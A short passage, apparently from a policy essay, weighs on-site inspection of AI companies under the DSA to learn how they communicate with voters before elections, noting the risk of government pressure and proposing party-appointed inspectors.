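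On-site inspectors could find out the most, because they can read the launch plans and question the engineers. The DSA already lets the Commission inspect a company's premises, appoint outside experts and order it to keep documents. An inspector might learn within a day why the reminder went to iPhones first. But a government that could examine how AI companies talk to voters before an election could also pressure those companies, and it would usually have an election of its own to win. Letting each major party name an inspector would reduce that danger, although the inspectors might never agree on a report.
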